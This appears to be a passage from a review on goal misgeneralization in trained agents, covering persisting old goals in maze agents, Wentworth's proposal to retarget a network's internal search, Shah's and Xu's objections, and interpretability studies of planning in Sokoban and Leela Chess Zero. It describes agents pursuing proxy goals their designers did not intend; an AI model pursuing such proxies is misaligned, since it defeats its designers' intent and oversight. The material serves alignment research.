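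Success was 39.6 percentage points higher when the same random codes described the agent's own position than when they described the goal. Better position information did not help in simpler mazes where coordinates already make up most of the observation. The finding about goals also has limits, because an agent can benefit from a richer goal description if its network can use it. With a network that used the agent's state to select among the numbers describing the goal, success was 63.2% with exact distances and 36.1% with learned ones.

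This may help explain why Swaminathan and colleagues obtained large gains from changing the goal input. On one robot-arm task, success rose from 4.4% to 55.4% when the goal was given as a direction and distance instead of raw coordinates. The new input depends on the agent's current position as well as the goal, so it also changes how the agent receives information about its own situation. But Swaminathan and colleagues' tasks included pushing objects, and their agents collected their own experience, so Sakib and colleagues' results may not apply.

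Giving the agent its goal as an input also doesn't prevent proxy goals. If every goal in training were at the end of a corridor, the agent could learn to go to the corridor end nearest the requested point. Changing the input would then send it to a different corridor, but it would still go to the end, because the designer would not have changed how the network uses the input.

### Goals learned one after another

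Training on several goals in sequence creates a different problem, because the old goals may remain. Brown and Young studied this in the most detail, using agents in 8×8 mazes that earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents each learned to reach one object, such as a red cross. The researchers then trained copies of each agent on each of eight further goals, with 3 million steps for each stage. They tested all the agents on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on as goals.

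When the goal changed, an agent's reward often dropped and then recovered quickly. It sometimes did not drop if the new object shared a feature the agent already pursued. This suggests that the second stage mostly reused the navigation skills from the first. But the earlier preferences persisted, so the second stage did not erase the first goal.

If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross.

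Which features matter also depends on details of the images. Crosses had the strongest influence on these agents. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. Shape influenced the agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues found a preference for colour. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied the colour preference in more than 1,000 agents and attributed it to how the agents had learned to detect the goal object. These results give little reason to expect either preference in a new environment.

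### Predicting which goals remain

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. Instead of simulating a network with 4.8 million weights, it simulates the training of just ten numbers, w. Each object has a list of features φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else. The value of the object to the agent is

V = φ · (Sw)

where S is a fixed table that describes how easily the agent learns about each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. When two objects A and B are present, the predicted probability of reaching A first is

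e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + 1)

The 1 represents reaching neither. Simulated training adjusts w to make reaching the goal more likely, but a second term in the objective stops the probability from approaching certainty. If there are no other objects, training stops when the goal's value equals a constant, 1/τ. The result is

w_new = w_old + Sᵀφ · (1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

In other words, each stage adds just enough value to the features of the current goal.

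Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, the agent never confuses them, w starts at zero and 1/τ is 2. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A red ring then already has a value of 1, so training on it adds only 1 more, split equally between red and ring. Red rises to 1.5 and ring to 0.5, while cross stays at 1.

| Feature | After red cross | After red cross, then red ring | After red ring only |
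|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The old feature keeps its value, the shared feature gains value, and the new feature gets only half the value it would otherwise have had. In this simplified case, the agent would prefer a red cross (2.5) to the red ring it had just trained on (2). The second stage contained no crosses, so nothing in it lowered their value.

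When the training mazes contain a distractor, an object that earns no reward, the model also lowers the value of the distractor's features. It lowers them more when the agent is more likely to go to the distractor. This implies that further training should remove an old goal more effectively if the object of that goal is present and the agent has to pass it by.

To fit the model, the researchers added agents that had trained with distractors, bringing the total to 298. The model uses the same 57 fitted constants for all of them. The next table compares the model with versions that ignore the order of the stages or use only the last stage. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly.

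| Model | Error on held-out training sequences | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7 |
| Order ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The percentages exclude near-ties and come from the data used for fitting, though the error was almost as low on held-out sequences. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when the researchers left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescaled the remaining probabilities. The version that used only the last stage did clearly worse, so an agent's earlier goals help predict what it will do. The order of those goals made little difference overall.

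All these agents used the same type of network and training algorithm, with only one run for each training sequence. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit more complicated goals.

The model's treatment of failure matters more for the question of entanglement, because the model has no separate term for skill. If an agent gets lost and reaches neither object, the model can only fit this by giving both objects a lower value. It therefore assumes that all these agents navigate equally well and differ only in their goals. Its good fit shows that this assumption works reasonably well for predicting choices, but an agent whose second stage had damaged its navigation would look like one that valued the objects less.

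## Could an agent's internal search be given a new goal?

Brown and Young's agents kept traces of their old goals after further training. Changing the goal of an agent that plans might leave fewer traces. If the agent chooses actions by searching for a way to reach a goal, one could overwrite that goal and use the same search to find a way to the new one.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), proposed giving a system's internal search a new goal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He called the idea "Just Retarget the Search". Engineers would find the system's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, find the process it uses to search for plans, and rewire that process to aim at the concept.

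For this to work, the system must already have a usable concept of the target. It must also have a retargetable search, meaning an internal planning process that would pursue a different goal if someone replaced its goal input. Interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what the parts of a network do, must be good enough to find the concept and the search and connect them.

Wentworth argues that successfully retargeting an agent's search would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goal its designers chose. The new goal would replace the proxy goal, and the agent would keep its competence because the search itself wouldn't change. Designers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that engineers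 would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was still forming.

### A concept to aim at

Wentworth expects a usable concept because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learning systems in the same environment tend to arrive at the same concepts. His *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) gives the example of a gas in a box. Small uncertainties about the molecules grow with each collision, until little besides the total energy helps predict what the gas will do later. Humans and AI systems trying to predict the gas therefore have good reason to use the same concept.

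It is less clear that this extends to human goals. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in a system's internal concepts than "human values", and that engineers would probably have to build the target from those concepts instead of finding it ready-made. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), his plan still ends in retargeting the search. A commenter objected that an AI with a different kind of mind might not find concepts such as love and humour natural, because they may depend on how human minds work.

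The CoinRun agent needs only a concept of a coin to be given the coin as a new goal, but it may lack even that. A search can't be aimed at something the network doesn't represent, however flexible it is.

### What Wentworth means by search

The follow-up post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The process need not solve every possible problem. Gathering information and carrying out the plan are separate abilities.

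Wentworth thinks people rarely plan by generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which is the cruder process many readers had pictured. Someone who needs groceries might start by looking for a gap in their calendar, because their time is scarce, and then choose the shop nearest to where they will be. They might then remember that frozen food has to go straight home and move the trip to the end of the day. Each step rules out many plans without listing any of them.

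Route-finding programs can also split a problem into smaller problems of the same kind. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can look for routes from Los Angeles to intermediate cities such as Sacramento, calling the same procedure with different start and end points. A search that calls itself this way has to be retargetable, even if its final destination never changes.

Such programs decide which intermediate states to explore first using a heuristic, an estimate of the cost of getting from a given state to the goal. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) compares heuristics to value functions in reinforcement learning, such as a critic's estimates. An agent with perfect estimates wouldn't need to search, since it could always move to the neighbouring state with the lowest remaining cost. Perfect estimates are usually intractable to compute, so planners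 use rough ones to guide their search.

### Why training might produce one

Wentworth starts from an argument in an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, that training favours compact, general procedures. If a policy needs only some of a network's weights, the others can vary, so many settings of the weights produce that policy and training is more likely to find it. Training on varied problems also requires skills that work across all of them, and one general procedure takes up less of the network than a separate solution for each problem. Wentworth adds that using search on subproblems is so widely useful that training should favour a search that accepts many goals over one with a single goal built in.

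The commenters disagreed about the compactness step. Ivan Vendrov argued that training favours networks with small weights, which needn't be networks with short descriptions. Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had tentative mathematical evidence that the two preferences were roughly equivalent. Vendrov also thought that the benefit of recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in, but he still considered this kind of search substantially more likely after reading the post. Thane Ruthenis gave another reason to expect it. An agent that often faces new and possibly fatal situations can't have memorized the right responses, so it has to be able to work them out.

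All of this depends on variety in training. An agent that only runs to the right end of a level has few different problems to solve, so Wentworth's argument gives little reason to expect a general search inside it.

*Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) points out that a network performs a limited number of steps each time it processes an input. It can't run a search of unlimited length, so it must approximate one with a series of heuristics. In that case, there might be no single process with one goal input to rewire.

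### Finding and rewiring the parts

According to *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023), the interpretability tools would have to break down and translate the system's internal logic accurately, identify which of its variables refer to which things in the world, and allow clean edits to that logic.

Wentworth thinks existing methods are far from being able to give an agent's internal search a new goal. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he considers using ROME, which changes a fact stored in a language model (for example, so that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome) by making a small, structured adjustment to its weights. He says such edits don't work robustly because the components they change have several unrelated meanings. In his view, this happens because researchers assume that neurons, or directions in activation space, are the network's units of meaning, when they should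 be discovering what its units are.

The maze agent's cheese-tracking channels, which did not respond only to cheese, presented a similar difficulty.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, commented on Wentworth's proposal that it was an interesting baseline, but he preferred schemes that would still be of some use with weaker interpretability tools, which give partial information that retargeting can't use. For example, if two AI systems debated each other, a debater that could see only whether certain neurons were active might still point out that its opponent was thinking about synthesizing pathogens.

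Shah also doubted that the systems we care about would contain a retargetable search. A system that can perform only 10¹⁵ operations cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but most of its skill would then lie in coming up with good candidates.

Suppose a maze agent generates ten routes, all leading to the top-right corner, and scores them against its goal. Changing the goal to the cheese changes how the agent scores routes but not which routes it generates. The agent will choose whichever route passes closest to the cheese and still end up in the corner.

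Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be equating search with brute force. He gave the example of A*, a standard search algorithm that uses a heuristic to avoid exploring most possibilities. Shah answered that A* has the same problem, because giving it a new goal would also require changing the heuristic. He thought A* heuristics were already very specific to their setting and goal, and would have to become much more specialized in more powerful systems.

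### An old table on a new grid

A small example makes the objection concrete. Take an open 10×10 grid with squares from (0,0) to (9,9), where each step goes up, down, left or right. For every square it reaches, A* adds the number of steps taken so far, g, to the estimated number remaining, h. It always explores next from the square with the lowest total:

f = g + h

One possible heuristic is the Manhattan distance, the number of steps to the goal if there are no walls. For a goal at (a, b), it is

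h(x, y) = |x − a| + |y − b|

Another possibility is a stored table of the exact distance from every square to one goal, (9,9). As long as the goal is (9,9), the formula and the table give the same distance for every square, such as 18 at (0,0).

If the goal moves to (0,9), it is 9 steps straight up from (0,0). Putting the new coordinates into the formula immediately gives the correct distance, but the table still contains distances to the old goal.

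| Square | Steps to the new goal | Manhattan distance, recomputed | Old table |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| (0,5) | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| (0,9), the new goal | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| (9,9), the old goal | 9 | 9 | 0 |

When the search starts from (0,0) with the recomputed formula, f is 9 for every square in the leftmost column and at least 11 for every other square, so A* explores only the 10 squares on the direct route. A square (x, y) is x + y steps from the start, and the old table's estimate of the remaining distance is 18 − x − y steps, so with that table f is 18 for every square and gives the search no guidance. Depending on how A* breaks ties, it may explore anywhere from 10 squares to all 100.

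The search still reaches the new goal eventually. An agent that skipped the search and always moved to the neighbouring square with the lowest entry would walk to (9,9), even if it started on the new goal.

The old table also overestimates, giving 18 steps where 9 are enough. A heuristic that never overestimates is called "admissible". *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) describes two algorithms that are guaranteed to reach an optimal policy from the starting state if their initial heuristic is admissible and there are no dead ends. The old table loses this guarantee when the goal moves, but the Manhattan distance is admissible for any goal on the grid. It would still be admissible if walls were added, because walls can't shorten a route.

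But walls would also give the table an advantage, because a table for one goal can include every detour, while the Manhattan distance doesn't account for walls. An agent trained to reach a single goal as efficiently as possible would therefore do better with the table.

### Chess without winning

Another commenter, Mark Xu, made a similar argument about Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish combines a retargetable search with specialized heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. Xu imagined changing its goal to having as many pawns as possible. (Players start with eight pawns and can't gain more, so the goal is trivial if taken literally, but keeping as many as possible until the end would illustrate the same point.) Heuristics for winning would no longer speed up the search. The endgame table, which stores results for positions with few pieces, would be useless, and one would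 probably have to recompute all of it.

The retargeted program would keep its model of how the pieces move and its ability to look ahead, but Xu argued that it would search far less efficiently. He thought that good heuristics multiply a search's speed, and compared the difference to that between shuffling a list at random until it is sorted and using an efficient sorting algorithm. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably require a separate learning process, and they might not exist.

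According to one reply, this may not matter much, because a system that generalizes well enough to be dangerous must be able to apply its skills to many tasks, and so might pursue a new goal adequately, if inefficiently. Xu expected the inefficiency to be a serious handicap even under moderate competition from systems that hadn't been retargeted.

Another commenter suggested that if engineers can identify a search's goal but can't change it without losing efficiency, they could restart training and adjust the process until the search forms around the right goal.

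### Heuristics that survive a change of goal

Wentworth answered that a search can generate its own heuristics. One general method is relaxation: ignoring some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the Manhattan distance as a heuristic. A search that used relaxation internally would produce a suitable heuristic whenever it received a new goal, so nobody would have to edit the heuristic separately.

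He also argued that many heuristics depend on the environment but very little on the goal. Looking for free time first helps a busy person plan a meeting, a workout or a holiday. In a maze, knowing that a corridor is a dead end saves time on the way to anything outside it. If he is right, the table of distances to (9,9) is an unusually bad case, because it contains only information about one goal.

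*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) gives some support to both sides. It studies planners that accept any goal and use a learned world model to predict the results of their actions. With the original measure of distance to the goal, success fell from 94% to 26% when the goals were four times further ahead. Replacing that measure with a learned estimate of the time needed to reach the goal raised success to 98% in both cases, with the same world model. A heuristic can therefore serve many goals and still be very effective.

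The result also supports Shah's view that much of a planner's competence lies in its heuristic, since changing only the heuristic took the planner from usually failing to almost always succeeding. But with a less accurate world model, the learned estimate achieved 34%, even after training on imagined states, while a simpler estimate based on position achieved 70%. An estimate of the time needed to reach a place might not help with a different kind of goal, such as keeping away from something.

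### Which goal to replace

Shah and Wentworth turned out to have been picturing different systems. Shah's was entirely one large A* search with a single permanent goal. He saw no reason why training it would produce general heuristics when heuristics specific to that goal would be more efficient.

Wentworth was thinking of a system that formulates useful subgoals, passes each one to a search subroutine and carries out the resulting plans. Shah found it hard to see what retargeting would mean here, because some part of the system already retargets the search constantly. If engineers replaced that part with a fixed concept of human values, the system might no longer function. If it did still function, Shah asked why training wouldn't already have put in a fixed concept of reward.

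Wentworth replied that engineers should replace only the goal of the "outermost call", the one that starts the whole process. The search would still set its own subgoals. In Keys and Chests, for example, the outermost goal might be to open chests, and the search would call itself with the subgoal of reaching a key. Replacing every goal with "reach a chest" would leave the agent stuck at locked chests, because it would no longer fetch the keys it needs.

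This answer persuaded Shah that a learned system could plausibly work this way, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. He still didn't know where the system's concepts would be, which could make it hard to point the search at one of them. He also still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing only a minor role.

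### Could a human's search be retargeted?

Shah asked whether it would be easy to retarget an adult human's search if one fully understood the person's brain and could edit it. He expected that it would not be. Wentworth expected that it would, but that the result would pursue its new target single-mindedly and so be very unlike a normal person.

Wentworth's evidence was the range of tasks people can take on. In the previous couple of years, an acquaintance called Benito had built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderated online debates and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. He had done many of these only once, so he couldn't have had specialized heuristics for each. Wentworth conceded that most people rarely use this ability and mostly rely on stored habits.

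The example is good evidence that people have a search that accepts many goals, but weaker evidence that one could replace a person's final goal. Benito presumably shipped the books because he wanted to do his job well, so the task was a new subgoal that served motives he already had. People are often much worse at tasks they don't care about, and replacing his final goal would lose whatever his existing motives contributed to his work.

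### What each side predicts

If Wentworth is right, overwriting the agent's outermost goal should make the agent pursue the new one competently. It should make new plans with new subgoals, even for goals it never pursued in training. On the two-measurement test, ΔP would be large and ΔC close to zero.

Shah's view implies that researchers would probably find no such goal input. If they did find one, changing it might have little effect because the agent would keep generating plans suited to the old goal. Xu's argument implies instead that the agent would pursue the new goal but need far more computation to do it well.

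Giving the edited agent more time to search would help distinguish these possibilities. In the grid example, A* with the old table still finds the new goal if it can explore enough squares, so its search is intact and only the heuristic is wrong. An agent that only follows the table will never reach the new goal, no matter how much time it has.

The experiments on the Craftax agent were a small-scale attempt to test Wentworth's proposal directly. *Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent had at least partly retargetable reflexes tied to particular goals, but no retargetable reasoning over long horizons. This is closer to what Shah expected, but Craftax gave the agent little need for a general search. Networks trained on Sokoban and chess are a better test, because there is evidence that they plan several moves ahead.

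## Do agents that learn to plan store the goal separately?

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The training levels have four boxes and four targets. In the version that *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* studies, the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

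In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays the game well without a built-in planning algorithm or model of the rules. Before each move, it runs through its three convolutional layers several times, usually three. Each run is called a tick. The network also keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue a calculation it has already started. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that waiting six steps at the start raised the network's success rate on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. We would expect extra time to help an agent that searches for a plan, but finding out whether this network does so requires examining its activations.

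### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for every square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does in the rest of the level, so the probes had to predict its future behaviour from its current activations.

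Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer, yet it did far better than a probe that received the agent's observation of that square. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares hardly helped. The network therefore seems to store the agent's plan for each square at the matching position in its grids of activations.

The predictions for all squares together form a map of arrows, which Bush and colleagues treat as the agent's plan. During the first few ticks of a level, chains of arrows grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the plan was a longer route that left the corridor open. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, its maps became steadily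 more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

The maps might still have had no effect on the agent's moves, so the researchers edited them. A probe has one direction w for each possible answer k, and they added this direction to the activations h at a chosen square:

h′ = h + w_k

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added "never" to the squares on the short route at every step, and added an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent followed the arrow. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of successes.

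| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random directions worked quite often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. The probe directions worked much better, so the arrows influence what the agent does.

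The researchers also made 200 levels that the agent always failed unless it had time to think, because it began by pushing a box into the entrance of a corridor it needed to use. Adding a suitable arrow to its plan, such as one for stepping into the corridor, could let it solve these levels without the thinking time.

In all of these experiments, the edits changed the agent's plan but not whatever produced the plan. The agent took a different route with the same skill, and it was still trying to get boxes onto targets. Finding the goal requires knowing how the network makes plans.

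### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines another network of the same type, trained for two billion steps, and finds that its plans are readable without probes. The researchers call 59 of its 96 channels path channels. A strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later moves, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

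Some of the network's filters start a plan by activating path channels at the boxes and next to the targets. Other filters, the plan extension kernels, then copy each activation to the neighbouring square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker filters copy activations between channels for different directions, which lets a path turn a corner.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 6. The agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In a simplified version of the "box right" channel, the plan grows like this:

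| Round | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one extension | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After two extensions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The filters alone would extend the chain onto square 6 and past it. The network prevents this by adding negative values at the target and at walls.

The negative values also let the network abandon a bad plan. If there is a wall on square 3, the network puts a negative value there, and the same filters that extend plans carry this value back to square 2 and then to square 1. This weakens the activation for pushing the box right, so another direction, such as down, can become the strongest at the box. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, so the strongest suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes,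 removing the connections that cause this inhibition left both routes active.

The researchers tested this account in several ways:

- They erased what the path channels remembered from the previous step, while letting the network recompute whatever it could from the current image. The success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3%.
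- They edited box-movement channels to make the agent choose a different action, which worked 86.3% of the time. Edits based on probes for box movements worked 82.5% of the time.
- They changed the negative values at obstacles to positive ones. In one level, the network then planned a path straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the neighbouring part of a plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

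The account also helped the researchers improve the agent. Its plans faded out on large boards because it had trained only on 10×10 grids. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain its plans by 1.2 let it solve a 40×40 version of a level that it had previously failed to solve. This improved its planning without changing what it planned for.

### Where is the goal?

A conventional search program has a replaceable part that scores plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues that the network's path activations play a similar role. Targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative activation. Both spread along the paths, and the network chooses the path with the strongest activation. The researchers therefore describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal.

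They also found that the activations, unlike a normal scoring function, don't record the length of a path. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, so a longer path should have a lower score. The agent still usually takes the shorter path, because its two ends meet sooner.

To show this, the researchers gave the network two partly finished plans for the same box, one with a path of length 13 and one with a path of length 7. The network chose the longer path when both plans had two squares left to fill in, but it chose the shorter path when the longer one had three squares left and the shorter one still had two.

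"Take the path that connects first" is thus a small proxy goal. It normally gives the same result as "take the shortest path", but the researchers could separate the two by starting the plans partway through. The proxy is also closely entangled with competence, because in this account the network stores no penalty for length, so the proxy can't be corrected without changing how the network builds plans.

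Much the same seems true of "push boxes onto targets". The targets affect a plan by starting the backward chains and stopping the forward ones. Neither study identifies a part of the network that scores finished plans against an objective. Bush and colleagues infer the goal of connecting boxes to targets from the plans themselves. The network made such plans even on boards with no agent, where no plan could earn reward, although it sometimes lost them after many steps. The network apparently starts building plans whenever there are boxes and targets to connect.

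Parts of this process would be useful for other goals. The extension filters represent that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, which is true wherever the box is going. If someone erased the signal for a target and wrote it at another square, the network could probably plan a route there. But as with the cheese in the maze, this would only give the agent a new destination.

A more ambitious edit would change the filters that detect targets so that they responded to blue squares instead. The new rule would last and apply in every level, and the rest of the planner might work as before. Neither study reports trying this. It could be difficult, because even the channels that track targets contain other information. One also tracks boxes and the agent's future path, and ablating it made a difference in 18 of 20 levels.

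Even if the edit worked, it would cover only goals that involve connecting boxes to some kind of place. If the designers wanted the agent to push exactly two boxes onto targets and leave the others alone, the network would need to count the boxes and stop planning for the rest, and nothing in the mechanism described so far does that. To keep all boxes off the targets, the network would need a way to choose where they should go instead.

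A replaceable objective could still be hidden in the unexplained parts of the network. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. Erasing the other channels' memory had little effect, but this doesn't rule out such an objective, because the targets are always visible and the network could work out its goal again at every step.

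### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a useful comparison because checkmate can happen anywhere on the board, so a network can't find its goal just by detecting an object or a marked square. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. Researchers have studied how the network chooses moves without the search program. It is a transformer, a network in which components called attention heads pass information between positions, here the 64 squares of the board. Training taught its policy to match the moves that the search program favoured.

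In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They counted both players' moves, so the third move is the one Leela would make after its opponent's reply. They replaced Leela's activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board.

Changing the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Changing the most influential of the unrelated squares lowered them by only 0.55 on average. A simple probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to an untrained copy of the network. A single attention head passes some of the information about the third move from the square where that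 move lands to the square where the first move lands.

These tests followed one line of play, so they could not show whether Leela compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended them to 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Disrupting the square where the third move of one line lands often made Leela more likely to begin the other line. Cruz also found weaker signs that Leela takes account of moves as far ahead as the seventh.

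Comparing two lines requires a standard for preferring one, but the experiments don't show where that standard is. They do suggest that some of the look-ahead is specialized. The attention head that passes information back from the third move mattered more when a line ended in checkmate, while another head mattered more when it didn't. If this look-ahead is adapted to particular ways of winning, it might work poorly for a different objective, as Xu argued about Stockfish's heuristics. Cruz cautions that he can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

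### Changing a preference without changing the look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the chess network Leela sometimes works out the right move and then plays another. They fed the activations from each layer into the network's output stage to see which move it would choose. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. In 87.3% of these, the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

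The look-ahead was still working. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, they got similar but somewhat weaker results. Leela's critic rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases. As in the CoinRun agent, the critic's ratings conflicted with the policy's choices even though the two shared most of one network.

The researchers suspected that the late layers had a general preference for safe moves. To measure such preferences, they took scores for concepts such as king safety and threats from an older chess program. If c is the score for a concept, s is the current position and s_m is the position after move m, the network's preference for the concept is

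Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)], summed over legal moves m

where π(m) is the probability of each move. This is the average change in the score if the network picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The researchers then calculated which direction in a layer's activations would increase the preference most, using positions from ordinary games, and moved the activations along that direction or against it.

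The best edit weakened the network's tendency to reduce its opponent's threats. It was applied at layer 13, just before the point where other moves usually overtook the correct ones, and it raised the share of solved puzzles in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the strength that worked best overall, the edited network solved 519 new puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. On the separate set of 8,648 puzzles, the edit recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Edits along random directions had much less effect.

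This preference for safety resembles a proxy goal because playing safe usually helps Leela win but hurts it in these unusual positions. The preference doesn't come from a flaw in the training objective. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on these puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The edit weakened the preference, and Leela then failed only about 1.5% of the puzzles it could solve before, so the preference and the look-ahead are at least partly separable.

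The true loss of competence may be larger than the loss measured on puzzles, because puzzles often reward bold moves. The final layer, where much of the shift to safe moves happens, also helps on puzzles that Leela already solves. Playing full games would test the edited network more fairly, because caution is more often the right policy there.

A preference for safety also concerns how to win, and the edited network was still trying to win. None of these studies gave Leela a different objective, such as keeping as many pawns as possible, and checked whether its look-ahead served that instead. None gave the Sokoban agent a new rule for where boxes should go. Evidence that a network plans is therefore not enough to show that it has a goal slot. The Sokoban results suggest that a network can search among possible plans while its goal is present only in how those plans begin and end. Replacing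 that goal would require changing the filters that start and stop the plans, then testing whether the agent could still solve new levels.

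## Why might training fuse goals with skills?

The Sokoban network's goal seems to exist only in the way its plans start and stop. Training gave it no direct reason to store the goal anywhere else, because reward arrives only when an agent both heads for the right thing and manages to get there. Many training algorithms change the network's weights in proportion to

Q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of that action. The formula adjusts every weight that influenced the action, whether it helped pick a destination or find the way there.

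Suppose an agent's preference for stepping towards the cheese is g × k, where g is how strongly the cheese attracts it and k is how well it can tell which way the cheese is. The agent behaves the same whether g is 2 and k is 3 or g is 3 and k is 2. Raising g by a small amount raises the product by k times that amount, so g grows faster when k is larger. Likewise, k grows faster when g is larger. If k is zero, training doesn't change g at all, so the agent in this toy network can't learn to seek cheese until it has some ability to tell which way the cheese is.

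### Shard theory

Alex Turner, who supervised the maze-editing project, and Quintin Pope built a theory of motivation around this role of reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes shards as influences on decisions, formed through reinforcement and active in particular contexts. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations. The resulting "friendship" shard includes both a liking for the friend's company and ways of enjoying it.

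Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a baby whose random movements bring a lollipop to its tongue. The sugar triggers reward, which strengthens whatever the brain was just doing, including a response that moves the hand towards bright red discs. On another day the baby cries, the lollipop comes within reach, and the same response moves the hand towards it. Reward now strengthens the crying too, and the two responses become linked. The baby therefore acquires its desire for lollipops and its ability to get them together, rather than one after the other.

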